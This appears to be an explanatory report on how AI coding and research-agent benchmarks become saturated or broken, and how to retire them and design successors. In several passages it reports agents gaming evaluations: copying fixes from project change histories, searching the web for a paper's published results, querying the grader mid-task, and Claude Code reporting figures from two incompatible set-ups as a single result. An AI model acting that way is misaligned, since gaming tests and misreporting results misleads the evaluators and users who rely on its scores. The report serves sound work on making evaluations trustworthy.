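That audit followed in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30%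 of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The audit could have missed faults, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. OpenAI could have checked for this with little extra work by reviewing a random sample of 100 of them. If reviewers had found no faults in the sample, OpenAI could have been 95% confident that no more than about 13 of the 445 (3%) were faulty.

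The leading model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' higher count of broken tasks, it passed at least 105. Some tests were weak enough to accept incomplete fixes. Models could also pass by copying solutions from the projects' change histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models did this.

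Repairing the benchmark was also an option. Removing the 249 tasks that the engineers rejected would leave 482, almost as many as SWE-bench Verified had. The leading model's score on those 482 could be anywhere from 70%, if it had passed every broken task, to 100%, if it had passed only 105 of them. The repaired benchmark would still have room to rank better models if the score were 70%, but not if it were 100%. The model's results for each task would show where its score falls in that range, without another run.

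OpenAI competes on both benchmarks, so it had an interest in each decision. When it criticised SWE-bench Verified, it was criticising its own work, but SWE-bench Pro belongs to a company partly owned by Meta, an OpenAI competitor. The engineers' reviews make the findings credible, and nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the faults to suit its models. Still, outside reviewers should repeat an audit like this before the rest of the field acts on it.

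Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" without explaining the label on its results page, but it still publishes scores for 484 of the 500 tasks, leaving out 16 that don't run reliably on its computers. It also blocks network access and deletes the history of later code changes, which stops agents from copying the fix during a run. These measures don't help if the model already saw the fix in training.

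These decisions also affect people other than the developers. The non-profit Center for AI Safety adopted SWE-bench Pro for its public dashboard of AI progress, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Anyone who followed OpenAI's advice in February had to reconsider less than five months later. Before recommending a replacement, a maintainer should audit it as strictly as the old benchmark. If no candidate passes, it is better to retire the old benchmark without naming a replacement.

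### Keeping an old benchmark as a minimum standard

A saturated benchmark can still show whether an agent meets a basic standard, which is useful to the many users who aren't choosing between the five best systems. For example, a small laboratory may want to know whether a cheap open model can reproduce papers at all, and a low score on CORE-Bench would quickly show that it can't.

Old benchmarks can also reveal when a software update has accidentally made an agent worse. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher on CORE-Bench v1.1 with version 0.122 of Codex than with version 0.130.0. With the newer version, the agent wrote about a quarter as much text. A maintainer who ran only harder benchmarks on the newest models could miss a drop like this.

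The argument against keeping a saturated benchmark is that people may read a pass as proof of ability. Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation can mean a task is "solved", but only if the benchmark was valid. Leaked answers raise scores, so a pass on a leaked benchmark proves little. A failure is more informative, provided the tests don't reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified has leaked answers and rejects some correct fixes, so small differences from a pass mark are hard to interpret.

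SWE-bench Verified would also set a low standard. In an earlier review, Epoch AI noted that experienced engineers could fix about 90% of its bugs in under an hour. Only three of the 500 would take more than four hours. A team that wants an agent to redesign a large program would learn little from a passing score.

A small benchmark makes a rough filter even when it is valid. Suppose an agent must solve 36 of CORE-Bench's 39 tasks to pass, and that its chance of success is the same on every task:

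| Agent's true success rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 95% | 87% |

This would reliably exclude the 80% agent, but it would also reject the 95% agent about once in eight attempts. Running each agent several times would help less than the table suggests, because an agent tends to fail the same tasks each time.

The old benchmark is worth keeping if its known faults are fixed, its answers are hard to look up and someone will maintain the software. CORE-Bench's answers still need to be made harder to look up, since its agents had full web access. In one failed run, GPT-5.4 couldn't find the data and searched for the paper's published results instead. Agents need the internet to install software, but the maintainer could give them access only to software libraries.

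A maintainer who keeps a saturated benchmark should publish only "pass" or "fail", with the pass mark and the date, and leave the result out of any ranking. A safety team needs a harder benchmark, because every new leading model will pass this one and the team will get no warning of further progress.

### Criteria and notice for a retirement

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven reasons to withdraw all or part of a benchmark. Its examples come from language-model tests, and the examples below adapt the criteria to research agents.

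| Reason | Possible example for research agents |
|---|---|
| Saturation | The five best agents all solve 37 to 39 of 39 tasks |
| Contamination | Models can recite the winning solution to a competition |
| Statistical bias | An agent scores well by always predicting the commonest answer |
| Many annotation errors | Reviewers find wrong answer keys in a fifth of the tasks |
| Obsolete task | Standard software now does the task automatically |
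| Outdated assumptions | The benchmark treats a 2024 result as the best published one |
| Changed meaning | Researchers now use a label in the data differently |

San Joaquin and colleagues suggest partial withdrawal for bias and contamination where a maintainer can rebalance the data or remove the leaked tasks. Obsolete tasks and outdated assumptions usually call for full retirement. For errors, the choice depends on how many tasks they affect. They deliberately set no thresholds and compare the criteria to case law, which develops through precedent. This leaves room for judgement, but it also lets a maintainer who favours one agent decide late. A rule published at launch, like the one for recognising saturation, reduces that risk.

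They also want government bodies or industry panels to be able to withdraw a benchmark, for example when its developers have run out of money. The body or panel would contact the developers, wait a fixed time for a reply and then publish its reasons. Developers could appeal to independent experts. This would be better than leaving the judgement to a company ranked on the benchmark, although a panel of such companies would have the same conflict of interest.

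They suggest that authorities could discourage the use of old benchmarks by blocking market access for models tested on them. This goes too far, because a developer might run an old benchmark only to check for accidental damage, as in the Codex case. Withdrawing a benchmark only for a stated purpose would still allow such checks.

A notice should appear wherever the benchmark does, including its leaderboard, code repository and paper page. It should give the affected version, the reasons and evidence, the date, an alternative if there is one, and advice on reading old scores. OpenAI's February announcement gave reasons, evidence and an alternative, but no transition period or way to appeal. A notice for an invented benchmark might read:

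> We will close the Bench R version 1.2 ranking on 1 March 2027 and ask that you not use it to compare agents after that date. Six of its 80 tasks have faults, which we list below. The five best verified agents each solved between 70 and 72 of the other 74, and we cannot tell them apart. You can still use those 74 tasks to compare older agents with each other, and they stay open as a minimum standard with a pass mark of 68. We recommend Bench S for new rankings. Outside reviewers audited its tasks in January. We will accept appeals and requests for the logs until 1 February, and three reviewers who do not work for any ranked company will reply within 30 days.

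San Joaquin and colleagues wrote two sample notices, using real faults and fictional dates. One withdraws part of the original SWE-bench and recommends SWE-bench Verified instead. Within a year of their paper, OpenAI had abandoned SWE-bench Verified. A maintainer should therefore date any recommendation and recheck it later.

### Archiving the scores

After the closing date, the maintainer should make the leaderboard read-only, mark it as retired, and keep the entry form with each score. The form needs to give the exact scaffold version because, as the Codex example shows, a table that listed only "GPT-5.1 in Codex" would hide a large difference between versions.

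Total scores aren't enough, because a later reader needs the results for each task to remove a faulty one and recalculate the ranking. OpenAI or Scale AI could do the same to settle whether a repaired SWE-bench Pro would still be useful. The agents' outputs and logs allow new measurements. METR, for example, studied software fixes using runs that Epoch AI had already made, so it didn't have to run any models.

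The archive should also contain the grading code, the reference solutions and a complete copy of each task's software and data, as far as licences allow. Download links eventually stop working, as one dataset link in CORE-Bench did. Without the original software versions, a correct old score could look wrong. One CORE-Bench question, for example, had different answers under Python 3.6 and Python 3.12.

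San Joaquin and colleagues recommend giving each version a digital object identifier, a permanent reference code that papers can cite. They also advise planning the archive when creating the benchmark and naming a contact to handle later requests. For a university project, the contact should be a library or department address, because the student who built the benchmark will probably leave.

The maintainer should publish the private answers only after retiring the benchmark for every purpose. While it remains a minimum standard, only the outside reviewers should have access to the full archive.

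## Building a successor

Once a maintainer closes a ranking, users need another place to compare the newest agents. A successor has to be hard enough that today's best agents can still improve on it, measure an ability that someone needs, and run alongside the old benchmark long enough to link the two sets of scores.

El Filali and Bedar (2026) suggest in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the best models should initially score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, which leaves room for improvement. They draw on advice from Ofir Press, a creator of SWE-bench, who also proposes judging a benchmark's usefulness by asking whether a system that solved it would make a person more productive.

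Starting that low requires many tasks. An agent that can do 5% of such tasks would score zero on a 20-task benchmark 36% of the time, and so look no better than an agent that can do none. With 100 tasks, it would score zero less than 1% of the time.

### Why difficulty is a poor aim

Broken tasks also keep scores low, so a maintainer who simply looks for tasks that agents fail will collect broken ones. Suppose a share $f$ of the candidate tasks is broken, and the best agent solves a share $q$ of the sound tasks and none of the broken ones. Among the tasks it fails, the broken share is

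$$\frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-q)}.$$

As an agent improves, broken tasks make up a larger share of its failures. If 10% of candidate tasks are broken and the agent solves 60% of the sound ones, broken tasks account for 22% of its failures. If it solves 95% of the sound ones, broken tasks account for 69%. FrontierMath's Tier 4 met the 10% guideline at launch, but faulty problems were still lowering its scores.

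A successor therefore needs evidence that each task is possible. MirrorCode's tasks are known to be possible because the agent must rebuild a program that already exists. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI favours such tasks because a maintainer can make them harder by choosing larger programs, without changing the set-up. When he spoke, models could already rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines, but not the hardest ones, which had around 100,000. Research tasks have no measure of size as simple as lines of code.

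### Recent papers with the method withheld

A published paper can also show that a task is possible. To build ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. They used GPT-5 to extract details such as the availability of code and the GPU memory required, filtered the list to 90 using those details, and had people choose the final five. Each task keeps the paper's data, evaluation scripts and baselines but not its method. Most of the 39 sub-tasks apply the agent's method to a different dataset or setting. When the team put the papers' methods back, the results came close to the published scores.

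An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. On average it produced valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks, and it beat the strongest baseline in one of its 15 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate of beating the baseline could be from 0.2% to 32%.

Even the one success was mixed. The task, explaining the predictions of time-series models, has two versions of its main measure. The agent scored 0.589 on one, well above the paper's 0.463. On the other it scored 0.525, below both the paper's 0.602 and the baseline's 0.573. The run counts as an improvement because the two changes average to a gain of 11.5%.

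ResearchGym scores an agent by dividing its result by the paper's. Going by the published results, an agent that resubmitted the strongest baselines unchanged would average about 0.95, only 0.05 below the score for matching the papers. The GPT-5 agent averaged 0.39. A successor should instead score the strongest baseline as 0 and the paper's method as 1. On ResearchGym's task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the difference between 0 and 1 would be only 1.3 points of accuracy. Results there vary by about 0.3 points from run to run, so the maintainer would have to average several runs.

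Garikaparthi and colleagues blocked 160 web addresses and limited searches to material from before October 2024 to prevent leaks, but neither step helps once a model has trained on the paper. They also tested giving the GPT-5 agent a short description of the missing idea, without code. The agent didn't beat the baseline on any of the five tasks, so its main difficulty was probably carrying out the work. Newer agents are better at that, so they would gain more from the same leak.

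Two other features need fixing before anyone copies the design. Agents can call the grader while they work, which amounts to test-set feedback. The grader also accepts an agent's best figure for each measure, even when the figures come from different methods. In one run, Claude Code reported about 79% both for matching images to text and for matching text to images, but the figures came from two incompatible set-ups, each of which scored 0.1% in the other direction, and the team threw the result out. A grader should run one submitted method on every measure.

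### Scores that can pass the best published result

AIRS-Bench leaves room in another way, by allowing scores above 1. The worst run scores 0 and the best published result scores 1. In one task, the agent decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The best published accuracy was 90.5%, and an agent reached 93.1% by combining two language models. If the worst run had an accuracy of 50%, that agent would score 1.19, and a later agent with 97% accuracy would score 1.69.

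Lupidi and colleagues found that agents beat the published result on four of the 20 tasks in at least one run. Some of those published results were easy to beat. For a task on forecasting ride-share data, the published result came from a general model not trained on that dataset, while the agent trained a model on it. For a task on ambiguous pronouns, the published result dated from 2020, and the agent started from a newer language model. A score above 1 may therefore mean only that the published result is out of date, so an expert in each field should check that result before release.

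The scale has no maximum, but it becomes less precise near the top. If an agent makes $m$ errors on the test, chance changes that number by about $\sqrt{m}$. The standard error of $\phi$, the logarithm behind the AIRS-Bench score, is then roughly

$$\frac{0.43}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

With 100 errors this is 0.04, and with 10 errors it is 0.14. A handful of test examples can therefore put two excellent agents far apart on the scale. Wrong labels in the test data would make the top of the scale unreliable even sooner.

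The maintainer also has to decide whether the result that scores 1 should change when somebody sets a new record. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) keeps it at the best result known when AIRS-Bench came out. Predicting which of 15 candidate programs was most promising before running one in full raised the paper's agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.729. Agents that made these predictions also set new records on two tasks. Resetting 1 to those records would have lowered every older agent's score on those tasks. It is better to keep the original result fixed at 1 and separately count the tasks on which an agent has beaten it.

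AIRS-Bench leaks more easily than ResearchGym. Its instructions name the public dataset behind each task, which contains the test answers, so an agent with unrestricted web access could download them. Meta, which owns the benchmark, also has 40 unreleased tasks involving images, video and audio. Foster and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, used results from those tasks to develop their agent. They kept the unreleased tasks separate from the 20 public ones, but other companies didn't have them to develop their own agents.

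### Unpublished questions judged by experts

Whoever writes an automatically scored task has to define in advance what counts as better. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this by asking researchers to judge papers that agents had written on questions the researchers had just answered themselves. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new tabular data differ from the data a model was built for.

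Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus GPU time. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. On a six-point scale, the personas paper got a 2 (reject) and the other paper got a 1 (strong reject). The agents started with sensible ideas but dropped them after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. They left more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on the second question in Codex, failed in much the same way, although it used up its budget in just over two days.

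Automatic checks could have missed the worst faults. The agents supplied code that reproduced all their results, so they would probably have scored well on a reproducibility test. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed. He called this "a huge leap". To recognise that mistake, a reviewer has to know what else the agent could have tried.

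The evidence is still thin. Two rejections are consistent with a true acceptance rate as high as 78%, although both reviewers were confident and neither paper came close to acceptance. The reviewers were co-authors of the study, knew that a machine had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead.

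Hiding the authors' identities would remove some of this bias but not the disagreement between reviewers. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same submissions, one rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a better model. Two judges mark each solution against a detailed scheme, and Google's AI solutions went through the same process anonymously, according to Greg Burnham of Epoch AI. For research, a maintainer could mix the agents' papers with papers on the same questions by people who hadn't seen the original, and have two outside experts mark them all.

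Each question is useful only for a short time. One of the two papers is already public, so later models may learn its findings. A set of 20 questions would cost $60,000 in model use per agent, excluding GPU time, and would take several days of an expert's time per paper. An independent group can organise this, as the Princeton-led team did, but it depends on researchers' goodwill and on developers' access rules. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

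### Tasks generated by machine

A language model can write tasks when people can't write them fast enough. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) used GPT-5 to propose 1,000 research topics, look for a suitable public dataset for each, and write the starting code and grader. Of the 1,000 topics, 914 passed the dataset check.

GPT-5 then attempted each task. If the attempt ended with an error or without a usable score, GPT-5 either repaired the code using the error message or wrote it again from scratch. The process accepted 555 tasks and discarded 359, with no human involved. Cai and colleagues next collected up to 256 attempts by GPT-5 at each accepted task:

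| Result | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always improved on the baseline | 175 | 31.5% |
| Sometimes improved on it | 185 | 33.3% |
| Gave valid solutions but never improved on it | 123 | 22.2% |
| Never gave a valid solution | 72 | 13.0% |

Cai and colleagues take the spread as evidence that the tasks range from easy to beyond GPT-5's ability. But they checked only that each task runs and returns a number, not whether the grader measures the right thing, whether the agent can find the answers, or whether any improvement is possible. The 195 tasks on which GPT-5 never improved are the obvious candidates for a hard benchmark, but broken tasks would also tend to be among them. If 10% of all 555 tasks were broken and GPT-5 never improved on those, they would make up 28% of the 195.

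Cai and colleagues built the tasks to train agents rather than rank them. They trained small models on GPT-5's successful attempts, and the models' average scores on MLGym, an existing benchmark, rose by between 5.7% and 9.1%. The generated tasks use MLGym's format, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with it. A maintainer needs to do more than keep the tasks private, because a developer with the same generator could train on thousands of similar ones.

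### Letting AI speed up the work

Adamczewski guessed that AI lets him build benchmarks twice as fast, though he noted that METR's research shows people are bad at estimating this. Burnham thinks that coming up with problems is the harder part, at least for Epoch's set of unsolved mathematics questions, and that AI isn't yet good at it. He also reviews every problem himself. If ideas and review take half of a six-month project and AI doubles the speed of the rest, the project takes four and a half months.

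Even that saving is worth having, but there is a conflict of interest when the same model writes the tasks and then competes on them. Suppose two models can each run 80% of candidate tasks without errors, their failures are independent, and each beats the baseline on half of the tasks it can run. If the maintainer keeps only the tasks that the model that wrote them can run, that model will score 50% and the other 40%, although they are equally able. The model that wrote the tasks may also have put a wrong assumption into the grader, and it can get credit for making the same assumption in its solution.

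Grading by AI has a similar weakness. El Filali and Bedar point out that the scores inherit the judge's biases. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the experts' objections. But both papers deserved rejection, so the study doesn't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one. A separate AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

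A maintainer can use AI safely for routine code and for finding faults. If models also write tasks, those models should come from several competing developers, and no model's score should include tasks it wrote. People should check a random sample of the accepted tasks, including ones that agents pass.

### Choosing between the four

| Source of tasks | How it fails over time | Grading | Could an independent body run it? |
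|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld methods (ResearchGym) | New models learn the papers | Automatic, but each grader takes skilled work to write | Yes; 15 runs take up to 180 GPU-hours and $150 in model fees |
| Open-ended scores (AIRS-Bench) | Answers are public, and top scores become noisy | Automatic | Yes, with a large budget; ten runs per task take 4,800 hours on H200 GPUs |
| Unpublished questions | Publication uses up each question | Days of expert time per paper | Yes, for a few questions a year |
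| Generated tasks | Developers can train on similar tasks | Automatic, after people have checked the graders | Yes, if it doesn't rely on one company's model |

Withheld methods are the best basis for a main ranking, because they come with proof that a better result is possible and a university can afford the runs. But five tasks are far too few, and the results for GPT-5 don't show how much room current agents have to improve. A maintainer could add tasks from unpublished papers, with their authors' consent, and test agents before the papers appear. A few expert-judged questions each year would show whether agents that improve on the ranking also get better at choosing and defending a line of research. The experts' marks should stay separate, because averaging them with the automatic scores would hide any difference between the two kinds of progress.

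### A handover timetable

If the best score rises as fast as it has on MLE-bench, about 3 points a month, it will gain about 18 points during the six months it takes to build a successor and another 9 during the three months when both benchmarks run. The maintainer should therefore start building when the best verified score is about 27 points below the ceiling.

| Stage | Month | What the maintainer does | When to move on |
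|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0 | Announces the plan, names outside reviewers and sets a budget | The money for the overlap runs is in place |
| Pilot | 0–2 | Tests ten tasks from the harder end of the planned range on the strongest agents | The best agent passes no more than two, and reviewers confirm that all ten are possible |
| Construction | 2–6 | Builds and checks the full set | Every task passes the release checks |
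| Overlap | 6–9 | Runs at least six agents, from weak to strong, on both benchmarks | The maintainer has corrected the faults that users report and rerun the affected tasks |
| Freeze | 9 | Fixes the successor as version 1.0, publishes the linked scores and closes the old ranking to new entries | Users have had three months' notice |
| Retirement | 12 | Retires the old ranking and archives its results | – |

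The pilot follows Burnham's advice to try out a few hard tasks before building the rest. Ten tasks are enough for a rough decision. If the best agent's true success rate is 10%, it will pass three or more only 7% of the time, and if the rate is 50%, it will pass two or fewer about 5% of the time. If the agent passes too many, the maintainer should redesign the tasks while the old ranking stays open.

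Maintainers will be most tempted to skip the overlap stage, because it means paying for runs on a benchmark that is about to close. For a successor with 50 tasks, 12-hour runs and three runs per task, the six agents would need 10,800 GPU-hours on the new benchmark alone. If leaked answers have already made the old scores meaningless, as on SWE-bench Verified, those scores are not worth linking to the new ones, and the maintainer should retire the ranking at once.
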